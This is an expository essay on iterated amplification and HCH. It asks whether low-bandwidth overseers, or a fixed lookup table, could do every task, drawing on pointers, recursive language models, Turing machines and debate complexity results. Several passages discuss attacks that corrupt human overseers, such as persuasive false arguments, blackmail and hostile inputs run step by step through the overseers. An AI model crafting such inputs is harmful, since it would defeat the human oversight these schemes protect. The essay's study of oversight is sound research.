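# Can a fixed set of answers to short questions do every task?

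## The proposal: a fixed table of answers to short questions

Iterated amplification is a method for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot perform or judge unaided. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed it in essays from 2016 onwards and in a later paper with colleagues at OpenAI. A person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives those to copies of an AI assistant. The assistant then learns to produce on its own the answers that the person and the copies reached together. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) still lists the method among the main techniques for keeping very capable systems under control.

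In one version of the proposal, nobody in the group ever sees more than a very short message, and every message comes from a finite list. A lookup table, which has one fixed response for each permitted message, could therefore do each person's job. The proposal thus depends on the claim that a fixed set of answers to short questions, consulted often enough, could recognise a face in a photograph or carry on a programme of research.

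### Copies consulting copies

Decomposition means splitting a task into subquestions that someone can answer without seeing the whole task. In an example of Christiano's, a person wants to know whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and asks a helper who has no ready answer but knows some smaller facts. The person asks how to measure solubility, and the helper replies that you see how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. In two further replies, the helper says that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar. The person can now work out that sugar is about six times as soluble, despite having known neither figure beforehand. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that many short, self-contained pieces of thinking can together do hard thinking in general.

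HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the same arrangement without any limit. In it, a man, say Hugh, has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh in effect consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Nobody can build this, but Christiano proposed it as a precise way to specify what a person's considered judgement would be, given unlimited help. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a non-profit organisation that studied the scheme, starts from a more practical version, in which a worker has fifteen minutes for each task and the total number of calls to such workers is capped. Removing the cap gives HCH.

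Amplification replaces the imaginary machine with a real one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls the human expert H and the current AI system X. Amplify^H(X) is H working with several copies of X. H receives a question Q and thinks of a useful subquestion, which X answers. After a fixed number of such exchanges, H writes an answer A to the original question. In the next step, distillation, X trains on many pairs of Q and A until it can produce such answers directly, without subquestions. H then uses the improved X to answer subquestions in the next round.

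At first X answers at random, so it doesn't help H. X soon learns the answers that H can give unaided. H can then use X to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers in turn. If H always uses two copies of X and X imitates the group perfectly, then after n rounds X does the work of 2^n − 1 people, which is more than a million after twenty rounds. OpenAI compares the process to the training of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go by imitating the results of its own slow search. The rules of Go determine who has won, whereas the only standard for a good answer here comes from how H splits questions and combines the replies.

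Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five toy problems. In one, X had to compute where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated many times. The decomposition split 2k repetitions into k repetitions followed by k more. X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposer, while ordinary training took tens of millions of worked examples.

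In these trials, a short hand-written program stood in for the human and decomposed the questions. In a sense, then, the experiments already had an overseer made of fixed rules, and those rules plus many calls were enough. But the programmers already knew a complete method for each problem, and the paper says its results give no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. It sketches one real task, comparing two designs for a city's public transport. Copies of X would separately assess usefulness, cost and risk. The question about cost would lead to one about construction, and that to a search for comparable projects. Somebody must still decide how much extra cost a shorter wait is worth.

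### Reading freely and reading very little

An overseer is whoever answers the queries or splits them up. William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, noticed that discussions of Christiano's scheme confused two different kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between fifteen minutes and a day, reads as much of the material as time allows, and takes requests in ordinary language. Even this time limit is demanding. Saunders asks whether a group could solve a problem from a mathematics textbook if nobody in it understood the subject and each member had only fifteen minutes with the book.

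A low-bandwidth overseer may see only queries from a small, finite set. A query is everything in view at one moment, including the question and any replies received so far. The overseer can pass larger material to other copies without reading it, using a label called a pointer. Saunders argues that if the high-bandwidth version fails at a task, the low-bandwidth version will too. If the high-bandwidth version succeeds, the low-bandwidth version may still fail, because the fifteen-minute pieces might not split further. He also warns against a kind of double counting, in which readers find the scheme plausible because they picture sensible people reading documents, then add Christiano's confidence, which was mostly in the low-bandwidth version.

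The reason for working with so little is security. A clever but false argument, a blackmail threat, or perhaps an odd string of words that happens to disrupt human judgement might turn a well-meaning overseer against the person they serve. Christiano calls any such input an attack. Extra copies of the overseer protect well against occasional lapses, because the others can outvote the one that errs. But if an argument reliably persuades this particular overseer, it will persuade every copy that reads it, and each may pass it on. In a larger group, there are also more places where an attack could start.

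Christiano's remedy is to keep splitting every input until nobody reads anything complicated enough to contain an attack. This works only if inputs can be split into pieces simpler than the simplest attack. People can also search a short list of queries for attacks in advance. He estimates that one person trying a new query every thirty seconds would try about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people would try two million. People looking for attacks should find them perhaps ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would, so a year's work by ten people equals roughly 20 million to 2 billion random queries.

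Later discussion took up two numbers from Christiano. He felt fairly safe in assuming that 10^8 queries, a hundred million, would contain no attack on a careful overseer. He felt fairly unsafe about 10^30 and did not know where in between the attacks would begin. These are one person's untested guesses, but the gap between them still matters because, at the most favourable rate above, the ten testers would need about 5 × 10^20 years to search the larger set.

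### How much fits into a query

The size of the list determines how much information a query can carry. Picking one item out of N takes log₂ N yes-or-no choices, or bits, which is about 27 bits for 10^8 items and about 100 for 10^30. Saunders converted these amounts into pixels and words. His figures for images, 6 to 24 pixels with sixteen possible shades of grey per pixel, are consistent with this, but his figure for typical English, 10 to 38 words, appears to be a mistake.

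The likely origin is Claude Shannon's estimate in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), based on word frequencies, that English carries 11.82 bits per word, or 2.62 bits per letter. Dividing 27 and 100 by 2.62 gives about 10 and 38, so Saunders's range fits letters. In words, the range would be about 2 to 8.

| What one query can hold | List of 10^8 | List of 10^30 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | 27 | 100 |
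| Pixels in sixteen shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Arbitrary lower-case letters | 5 | 21 |
| English words, at 11.82 bits each | 2 | 8 |
| English words, at one bit per letter | 6 | 22 |

The last row uses another of Shannon's estimates. A reader who has already seen up to a hundred letters of a passage can guess much of what follows, which reduces the information to roughly one bit per letter. This estimate favors the proposal, because a query has no preceding text to make it easier to predict. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the measurement with four language models and found that in ordinary web text the next character keeps getting easier to predict as the preceding text grows to around 10,000 characters. Much of the predictability of English thus comes from context that a short question lacks, so the row with 2 and 8 words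 is more accurate.

These are averages and not limits on length. Christiano has in mind a list of the likeliest queries (elsewhere he speaks of the billion most common ones), so a long but very ordinary question could have a place on it when a short and peculiar one did not. The squeeze comes more from the replies. Here is how part of a table for the salt question might look:

| Query: everything in view | Fixed response |
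|---|---|
| "Salt or sugar: which dissolves more?" | Ask for the grams of salt per litre |
| The same question, with the reply "360" | Ask for the grams of sugar per litre |
| The same question, with the replies "360" and "2000" | Answer "sugar" |

The bottom row takes up the most space in the fixed table. If each reply can be any whole number from 0 to 9,999, the table needs a separate row for every pair of numbers. That makes 10^8 rows and uses up the entire list on one question about salt. Splitting the comparison as well avoids this. One copy passes the two numbers on without reading them, and others compare them digit by digit. This needs rows for only a hundred pairs of digits, and the same rows work for every other comparison of numbers. Throughout low-bandwidth work, steps that a person would hardly notice become separate tasks, and a row is worth including if it is useful in many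 different problems.

### From the overseer to the table

Saunders pointed out that if the set of queries is finite, one could in principle ask the human overseer every query, record the responses in a table, and then use the table in place of the human. The table gives the same responses to the same queries, so a tree of calls to the table produces the same result as a tree of calls to the human. Anyone who thinks an amplified lookup table could not accomplish some task should therefore conclude that a low-bandwidth human overseer could not accomplish it either.

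Shannon had used the same idea for a more modest purpose, compressing text. His method needed a person to guess the letters and an identical twin at the other end of the line to make the same guesses. He noted that there are only finitely many sequences of N letters, so one could ask the person for a guess after each sequence and use the list of guesses in place of the twin.

The step needs two conditions. First, no copy may carry private memories from one query to the next, because anything it remembered would be part of what it sees. Ought meets this condition by having workers leave notes in a shared workspace and see only a fixed, finite portion of it at a time. Second, each query must have one fixed response, although human answers vary with mood and luck. For a careful overseer, losing that variation seems a small loss, and possibly a gain.

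Five hundred people could fill a table for 10^8 queries in a year if each entry took thirty seconds, the pace Christiano assumed for testers. A table for 10^30 queries can exist only in principle, so a trained person has to stand in for it, but the equivalence still holds.

Human overseers who each see only a handful of words can use little of their common sense and are unlikely to notice if something is going wrong. The intelligence therefore has to come from somewhere else. Saunders concluded that the low-bandwidth scheme is poorly described as an AI learning to reason from humans. People would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, in steps small enough for the table, and the AI would learn from those steps. This argument does not show that the table must fail, but it removes one reason to expect success, which is that people with common sense supply the answers.

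### What it would mean to cover every task

The claim that a table could "do every task" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

The weakest claim is that the system reaches the answer eventually. Ought would like a guarantee that, roughly, for any task and any achievable quality of solution, the system can reach that quality with some finite amount of computation. The guarantee sets no limit on that amount, so a tree with more calls than there are atoms in the galaxy would satisfy it. *Towards formalizing universality* raises the corresponding doubt, that there may be effective kinds of reasoning that humans fundamentally cannot understand, however large the team. Christiano calls a set of responses universal if it can reach any level of ability given enough copies, time and data, and he hopes that a small universal set exists, a "core" for reasoning.

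The system could instead be compared with a person who has the same information. Christiano accepts that splitting tasks finely destroys some abilities that individual people have, so an amplified system might have no French of its own and need to consult a dictionary. Whether this counts as failure depends on what the system may look up. A bilingual person translating a sentence also draws on years of remembered French. If the system gets only the sentence, the comparison just measures how much French is in the table. A fair comparison would give the system the books and recordings from which someone could learn French, and test whether it can get as much out of them through short queries as a person does. *Towards formalizing universality* sets a related but higher standard, requiring a question-answering system to be better informed than any particular simpler computation.

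Another standard is practical efficiency, which is closest to Christiano's aim. Saunders summarises this aim as producing an agent as capable as some known machine-learning algorithm that lacks its safety properties, with a reasonable amount of extra training. Christiano does not claim that the agent could directly solve every problem a human can. In the toy experiments of Christiano and colleagues, running the decompositions directly as a recursive program was inefficient on all five tasks, and distillation made the answers quick to compute. The distilled network received the whole problem as input and could find shortcuts that no overseer had used. Its speed is therefore no evidence about the table, which still has to produce answers good enough for the network to learn from.

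## Working on objects too large to read

If every message is literal text from the permitted list, a large group of overseers takes in no more than its first member does. The group therefore lacks the advantage of a hundred people who can together read a library that none of them could read alone.

The first overseer must receive the task as one of the N permitted queries. The table fixes the overseer's response to that query, including any subquestions, which in turn fix the responses of the next copies, and so on through the tree. The whole tree can therefore give at most N different answers. With N = 10^8, its answer can depend on only about 27 bits of the task. A photograph of 100 by 100 pixels in sixteen shades of grey contains 40,000 bits. Somebody would have to shrink it to 27 bits before the first overseer saw it, and any two photographs that shrank to the same 27 bits would get the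 same answer, even if one showed a cat and the other a bus. Extra copies may still help with a task that is short to state and slow to work out, but every intermediate result has to fit in messages of the same limited size.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* that letting a language model call copies of itself can greatly reduce the working memory each copy needs. But each copy still needs enough memory to hold the part of the input it has to read. If the answer is one sentence hidden in a long document, the copies need a way to fetch that sentence, and splitting the question doesn't provide one. Ought gives a plainer example, sorting a list of a million items. With literal messages the work can't begin, because the list doesn't fit in a message to the first worker.

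### Messages that contain pointers

Christiano's solution, meta-execution, stores the object outside anyone's view and lets overseers refer to it. Each message contains text and pointers to other messages or to overseers. Because those messages can contain pointers too, a tree of small messages can represent an object of any size. In an example from Ought, one message describes a word as starting with letter #4 and continuing with letters #5, and message #4 contains the letter "R". An overseer who sees only the first message knows there is a word but not which one.

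Work begins with a question like "What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?", where the colours are pointers. The input might be a book, but the first overseer sees only that sentence. There are four things an overseer can do:

- look at the message behind a pointer
- create a new overseer and receive a pointer to it
- send a message to an overseer and see the reply
- finish, by replying to whoever asked.

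A sender can also build new objects inside a message. For instance, an overseer could ask for the smallest element of (the list with first element [green] and remaining elements [purple]). The recipient sees one pointer in place of the words in parentheses, and neither the overseer nor the recipient has to read the list.

This removes the 27-bit limit on the task as a whole. The photograph no longer has to fit into the first query, because its pixels enter the computation when a copy looks at them. Each copy still sees very little, but thousands of copies can look at different places, and the final answer can depend on all of them. For the list of queries to stay finite, the labels must also carry no information of their own. If every stored message had a unique serial number, the serial numbers alone would soon create more distinct queries than the list could hold, so overseers have to see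 the same few labels whatever the labels refer to.

Meta-execution never alters existing objects, including overseers. An overseer who asks for a sorted version of [purple] gets a new pointer, say [black], and [purple] stays as it was. When overseer A answers a question, the system keeps the original A, who has never seen the question, alongside a new version who remembers it. Anyone with the right pointer can put the next question to either. Christiano's reason is that programs that change stored data depend on unwritten expectations about who may change what, and those expectations differ from program to program. An overseer who sees only a few words can't know them. If nothing changes, the overseer only has to work out what reply would help the person who asked.

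The overseers who remember are hard to handle with a lookup table, because anything they remember has to be part of the query. A conversation of more than a few exchanges would be too long for the table unless pointers also replaced its earlier parts.

Ought's *Patchwork* is a small experimental program that implements most of these ideas. A person using it sees a question, a scratchpad and any subquestions asked so far. Hidden material appears as a "locked" pointer such as $12. The person can ask a subquestion, unlock a pointer, rewrite the scratchpad or reply. The program assumes that a person who sees the same thing twice will respond the same way, so it records each response in what is effectively a lookup table and reuses it when the same view recurs. A locked pointer looks the same whatever is behind it, so one recorded response can serve for every possible value. Patchwork's demonstration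 task is checking whether a list is in order, and a few responses recorded on one list can be reused for much of the next.

### A multiplication in single digits

Ought introduces its schemes with the example of multiplying 351 by 5019. A worker with fifteen minutes can split this into subquestions such as 300 × 5019 and combine the answers. A table with literal messages would need a separate row for every pair of numbers, as in the salt example.

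With pointers, no overseer needs to see more than a few single digits. Suppose that a chain of messages holds each number, starting from the right. The first message for 351 says "1, then [the rest]", the next says "5, then [the rest]", the next "3, then [the rest]", and the last says "end". This is everything the first overseer sees:

| Query: everything in view | Fixed response |
|---|---|
| "Multiply [A] by [B]" | Look at [A] |
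| The same, and "[A] is 1, then [C]" | Ask "Multiply [B] by 1, carrying 0" |
| The same, and the reply [D] | Ask "Multiply [C] by [B]" |
| The same, and the reply [E] | Ask "Add [D] to (0, then [E]), carrying 0" |
| The same, and the reply [F] | Reply [F] |

[D] refers to 5,019, and [E] refers to 35 × 5,019, or 175,665. Appending a zero to [E] multiplies it by ten, so [F] refers to the sum 5,019 + 1,756,650 = 1,761,669. The first overseer learns none of these numbers, nor even how many digits [A] has.

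The copy that receives "Multiply [C] by [B]" follows the same rows for 35, and passes on the 3 to another copy. That copy passes on what remains, which is "end", and the reply to that is simply "end". Meanwhile, other copies multiply 5,019 by one digit at a time. Here is what the first of them sees when the digit is 5:

| Query: everything in view | Fixed response |
|---|---|
| "Multiply [B] by 5, carrying 0" | Look at [B] |
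| The same, and "[B] is 9, then [G]" | Ask "Multiply [G] by 5, carrying 4" |
| The same, and the reply [H] | Reply "5, then [H]" |

The middle row contains 5 × 9 = 45, so this copy keeps the 5 and carries the 4. The next copy gets a 1, computes 5 × 1 + 4 = 9 and carries nothing. The next gets a 0 and keeps a 0. The one after that gets a 5, keeps a 5 and carries 2, and the last gets "end" and writes down the 2. From right to left the digits are 5, 9, 0, 5 and 2, which makes 25,095. Addition works the same way, with each copy getting two digits and a carry.

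The full calculation takes 40 overseers and 140 queries. The table needs about 2,500 rows, roughly 2,000 for multiplying by a single digit and 500 for adding. The same rows can multiply numbers with a million digits each, given many more calls, so the size of an object doesn't necessarily limit what a small table can do. But the multiplication rows work because they contain a complete method that people already knew, and pointers don't provide such a method for recognising a cat.

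### Getting an answer out

The first overseer's reply is a pointer, so a person outside the system still has to find out what it points to. Christiano's procedure uses a series of narrower questions. The first is "What string should the agent output?" The next questions are what the string's first character is, what remains after it, and so on. For each character, there are further questions about what its numeric code is, whether that code is zero, and whether it is even or odd.

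The first "1" in 1,761,669 has code number 49, which is not zero and is odd. Half of 49, rounded down, is 24, which is even. The halving continues through 12, 6, 3 and 1 to 0, giving seven answers about zero and six about odd or even, which together determine the character. If a reply isn't a plain yes or no, the procedure repeats the question. An output can therefore be as long as a book, even though each reply about it is only yes or no. Another question is what state the agent should end up in, but the procedure can store that reply unchanged, including its pointers.

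Christiano adds a budget so that the questions can't go on forever. The first overseer might have 10^9 operations, and each look or message uses one. Anyone who sends a question passes on part of their remaining budget, and the recipient returns whatever they don't use. An overseer who runs out has to reply at once, even if only to explain that they ran over and ask for more.

The overseer can see the budget, which causes trouble for a table. If the overseer saw the exact figure, each row might need a billion versions. Showing only the nearest power of ten, as Ought suggests and as Christiano did in some of his programs, would cut this to about ten. Another option is to put the figure behind a pointer and let overseers ask questions about it.

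The group may still be open to attack. The forum comments collected as *All of eric_langlois's Comments + Replies* argue that small views make each overseer harder to corrupt but leave the whole system quite vulnerable to hostile inputs. This is because meta-execution appears able to run any computer program, with the program's data behind one pointer and its current position behind another. If so, a hostile input might be a program that the overseers carry out one harmless-looking step at a time. The multiplication table above is safe from this, since no string of digits can make it do anything except multiply. A table that could follow instructions in its input would be much more exposed, and a system meant for every task would presumably need to follow some.

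### When a subquestion is simpler

Christiano's defence against attacks is to split queries until they are too simple to contain an attack. This requires a measure of how complicated a query is, which he bases on how likely the query is to come up.

Suppose somebody asks him to pick a query at random. He might type a random string, or ask about an event in his life, or divide up all possible questions and toss a coin at each branch. Half of the time, he does something that matters more for the argument. He picks a random query, considers how the group would answer it, and chooses at random one of the subquestions that arise. If µ(Q) is the probability that he ends up with query Q, then the complexity of Q is

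k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, complexity is measured in bits, and a one-in-a-million query has a complexity of about 20 bits. Probabilities add up to one, so at most 2^27 queries, or about 134 million, can have a complexity of 27 bits or less. Any limit on complexity therefore also limits the length of the list.

Now take the subquestion "When did [a] happen?". It could arise from "Was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?", from "Was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?" or from many other questions. Call the subquestion Q′ and the questions that lead to it Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and suppose that answering any question involves m subquestions. Each route to Q′ adds to its probability, so

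µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2m.

The 2 is there because Christiano uses this strategy half of the time, and the m because he then picks one of m subquestions. Q′ is certain to be simpler than Q₁ if Q₁ accounts for less than 1/(2m) of the total probability in the brackets. With sixteen subquestions, that is 1/32, so someone who sees only the subquestion must have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing that it came from Q₁. Since 32 is 2^5, the subquestion has to drop about 5 bits of information about the original. If 64 equally likely questions lead to the same subquestion, it is at least twice as probable as any of them, and so at least one bit simpler. If only one question leads to it, the subquestion can be up to five bits more complex than that question under the formula.

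Christiano thinks the situation is better than this, partly because his other strategies may also produce a plain subquestion. Pointers help too, because "When did [a] happen?" fits any event, and the instruction to multiply [G] by 5, carrying 4, comes up in a huge number of calculations.

The argument is weaker for what an overseer sees after replies arrive. That view contains the original question plus the replies, and only that question could have led to it. The formula doesn't make such a view simpler than the question. If the replies are pointers, they add little, but a complicated question stays complicated until somebody moves parts of it out of the overseer's view.

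Christiano says this cannot be the right definition and expects that someone will find a better one. He suspects that the decomposition must also form a small-set expander, a network in which any small collection of subquestions leads back to a much larger collection of questions, but he did not do that analysis. The measure is also hard to specify, because µ depends on one person's imagination and on how the group splits questions. It measures rarity rather than danger, so a misleading argument that everyone has heard would count as simple, and people would still have to search the simple queries for attacks.

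### Recursive language models

Researchers have since built working systems that handle long texts in a similar way. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) give a language model a text that may be far longer than the model can read at once. A programming session stores the text in a variable, whose name serves as a pointer, and the model at first sees only a short description that includes the text's length and opening words. The model then writes code that searches the text, cuts it up and sends pieces to other models with questions about them. The session shortens anything it prints, which pushes the model to keep long results in variables too.

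When a model calls a copy of itself, the copy works on its own piece without seeing the rest. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) later formalizes this with a function that selects, from the complete record of a computation, the one frame the model reads at each step. A low-bandwidth overseer also sees only one frame at a time, but a much smaller one. The code here can also change its variables, run loops and combine replies without help from any model, whereas in meta-execution overseers would have to do all of that in small steps.

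Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of task, with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the questions about pieces. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about large collections of code. In BrowseComp-Plus, the answer to each question is spread over several of a thousand documents. OOLONG requires the system to label nearly every entry in a long list by meaning and then compute totals from the labels. OOLONG-Pairs requires it to consider nearly every pair of entries. Lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that models read, and a perfect score is 100.

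| Task | Length | GPT-5 alone | Code but no calls | One level of calls | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents exceeded the 272,000 tokens it could read. On that task and on CodeQA, most of the gain came from searching the text with code, and calls to other models added little. The two OOLONG tasks are closer to what a tree of overseers would have to do, because almost every entry matters and a keyword search can't label entries by meaning. Calls to other models made a large difference on these tasks, and on OOLONG-Pairs each further level of calls helped.

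The results depended heavily on the model in charge. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 66.0 on CodeQA with code alone but 44.0 with three levels of calls. Zhang and colleagues attribute its losses at greater depth to programming mistakes that spread through the calls. They also tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems made of interdependent parts. One level of calls raised its overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%. Adding hints on how to split the problems raised the mathematics score to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%, so access to the pieces was not enough by itself for these problems.

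*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated two of the tests with other open models and got mixed results. On OOLONG, one level of calls raised DeepSeek v3.2's score from 0 to 42.1, but a second level lowered it to 33.7. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 when it read the text directly, 60.0 with one level of calls, and 55.0 with two. These figures come from single runs of twenty questions each. DeepSeek's zero is also misleading, because the model had found answers but wrote them in the wrong format.

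In one of Wang's failures, DeepSeek had to find some "magic numbers" hidden in a long text. With two levels of calls, it answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. It had replied from general knowledge instead of using the text behind the pointer. A lookup table could make the same mistake if a row contained a likely answer instead of an instruction for the overseer to look at the text.

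The pieces in these systems are also enormous by Christiano's standards. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 in its instructions that each model it calls can handle around 500,000 characters. At one bit per letter, Shannon's estimate for text with plenty of context, that is 500,000 bits. A query from a list of 10^8 has 27 bits, about 18,500 times fewer, and a query from a list of 10^30, the size that Christiano already considered unsafe, has 100 bits, 5,000 times fewer. The number of ordinary English texts of that length is itself about 150,000 digits long. Even the 10,000-character extract used as an example in the instructions has about 370 times as many bits as a query from the shorter list. These experiments are therefore good evidence that pointers let a high-bandwidth overseer work on texts it could never read whole. They don't test whether the reading inside each piece can be split again,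 down to a few words at a time.

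## What a finite table can compute

A table of about 2,500 rows can multiply numbers of any length if the digits are stored outside it. With outside storage, a fixed table can do far more than multiply. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described machines that consist of a small fixed set of rules and an unlimited tape, and argued that they can carry out any calculation a person could do by following explicit instructions. Nobody can prove this claim, known as the Church–Turing thesis, because "following explicit instructions" is an informal idea. But mathematicians have since proposed many other definitions of computation, and none of the accepted ones goes beyond what Turing's machines can do.

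### A machine made of lookups

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, with one symbol in each, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, which are its only memory apart from the tape. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state:

(state, symbol) → (new symbol, direction, new state).

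The machine below adds one to a binary number. It starts in the state "seek", with its head on the leftmost digit.

| State and symbol in view | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| seek, 0 | 0 | right | seek |
| seek, 1 | 1 | right | seek |
| seek, blank | blank | left | carry |
| carry, 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry, 0 | 1 | none | stop |
| carry, blank | 1 | none | stop |

Suppose the tape contains 1011, which is eleven. The first four lookups take the head to the right, past the end of the number. The fifth finds a blank, so the head goes back to the last digit and the state becomes "carry". Three more lookups finish the job:

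| Lookup | Tape before | Digit in view | Row used | Tape after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1011 | fourth | carry, 1 | 1010 |
| 7 | 1010 | third | carry, 1 | 1000 |
| 8 | 1000 | second | carry, 0 | 1100 |

The result, 1100, is twelve. Each lookup is one query, consisting of the state and the symbol.

### Small tables that can run any program

This machine can only add one. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape starts with an encoded description of that machine and its input. The universal machine's rules never change, so running a different program only requires changing what is on the tape.

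Shannon asked in 1956 how small such a machine could be. These are the smallest known sizes according to Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*:

| States | Symbols | States × symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 30 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 2 | 18 | 36 |

*Four Small Universal Turing Machines* (Neary and Woods, 2009) describes a machine with five states and five symbols that can run any program. The machine leaves some combinations of state and symbol unused, so its table has only 22 rules and fits on an index card.

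Such small tables are slow because they simulate other machines indirectly. *What can we learn from universal Turing machines?* (2021) explains that a tiny universal machine simulates some other simple system, which in turn can simulate any Turing machine. For the machines with two to five symbols that Neary and Woods designed, simulating t steps of another machine takes time proportional to t⁶. Simulating a thousand steps could therefore take something like 10^18 steps.

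Even smaller machines become universal if the tape isn't blank to begin with. Two states and four symbols are enough if a suitable pattern repeats forever on both sides of the input. In 2007 Alex Smith proved a similar result for a machine with two states and three symbols, but its tape needs an infinite pattern that never repeats. In both cases, writing the pattern is part of the computation. Restrictions can make universal machines larger. In a reversible machine, each situation can have come from only one earlier situation. The smallest known universal reversible machine with three states needs 600 symbols, according to *On Small Universal Reversible Turing Machines* (2026), compared with nine for an ordinary machine with three states.

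Language models depend on storage in the same way. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, notes that a deterministic model with a limit on input length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. With an external read-write memory, Google's Flan-U-PaLM simulated a universal Turing machine with 15 states.

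Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) then replaced the separate memory with a queue of symbols in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. At each step, the system looks up a fixed response to the first two symbols, adds the response to the back of the queue and deletes the first symbol. The system has 262 symbols and 2,027 rules. A pair of symbols carries about 16 bits, compared with the 27 bits needed to specify a query from a list of 10^8. They checked that Gemini 1.5 Pro gives the correct response for every rule, so the model can run any program for as long as somebody keeps feeding it the queue. Only 16 of the rules make the queue longer, but without them the storage could never grow and the system would not be universal.

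With 1,000 symbols in the queue, moving the simulated head one cell to the left takes 2,000 lookups, and moving it one cell to the right takes almost a billion. Overseers with pointers could simulate each step of the 15-state machine with three queries and a lookup table of about 200 rows. One pointer would lead to the cells on the left of the head and another to the cells on the right, so an overseer could look at one neighbouring cell and hand the new situation to another copy.

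### What amplification and debate could reach

Complexity theory sorts problems by how quickly the time or memory they need grows as the question gets longer. Growth is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of the length, such as n³, and exponential if it is more like 2^n. A complexity class is a set of yes-or-no problems with similar needs. Each class in this table contains all the classes above it:

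| Class | What it contains | Method known to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that a program can answer in polynomial time | Imitating one person's answers |
| NP | Problems where a program can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time | Judging answers that an AI proposes |
| PSPACE | Problems that a program can answer with polynomial memory, however long it takes | Debate |
| EXP | Problems that a program can answer in exponential time | HCH with literal messages |
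| NEXP | Problems where a program can check a proof of "yes" in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Problems that some program always answers correctly in the end | HCH with pointers |

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gave the first results of this kind. In debate, two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave more true and useful information. Irving and colleagues replace the human with a polynomial-time program and prove that, for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose this program so that perfect play by both debaters produces the right answer within polynomially many statements.

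One example is counting the primes below a million, of which there are 78,498. If one debater gives a different number, it must also state how many primes are in the lower half of the range. At least one half must then have a false count, and the other debater identifies that half. The first debater must then divide it in the same way, and the process repeats. After about twenty rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge never has to count the primes, but the method fails if the second debater can't tell which half is wrong.

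Amplification resembles another definition of PSPACE, which allows a problem to branch into an enormous tree of subproblems if the tree's depth is polynomial. Irving and colleagues therefore expected the two methods to have similar power in theory. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised an earlier result for HCH from PSPACE to EXP. Copies in weak HCH exchange only literal text, while strong HCH also allows pointers in their messages.

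The proof has people run a Turing machine by asking questions about its history, such as "What are the state and the symbol under the head at step i?" and "What is the symbol j cells from the head at step i?" Either one can be answered by asking two or three similar questions about step i − 1, and everybody knows the answers for step 0. The questions stay short even for a very long computation, because it takes only 100 bits to name one of 2^100 steps. But the tree of questions at least roughly doubles in size with each step, so a 100-step program would need around 10^30 questions. If people could reuse recorded answers, they would need only about 10,000 different questions.

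Pointers let the tape be as long as the program requires without any message having to contain it. Strong HCH can therefore solve every problem in R, the class of problems that some program can always answer.

These theorems assume that the trained AI reaches a perfect optimum with no limit on its computing power, and that the person answers every polynomial-time problem without error, however large. Real people can't reliably multiply even a few hundred numbers in their heads. Complexity classes also describe what happens as questions grow without limit, but queries from a fixed list can't grow that way. In Hubinger's proof for weak HCH, the numbers i and j must both fit into the query. If they share 27 bits, they can cover only about 10,000 steps, and 100 bits would cover about 10^15. So the result for EXP doesn't carry over to a fixed table with literal messages, but the result for R uses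 pointers and doesn't need long queries.

Irving and colleagues call their arguments "analogies only" and do not expect trainable systems to solve everything in PSPACE. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) also leaves the practical question open, noting that amplification would fall short if hard tasks need flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce.

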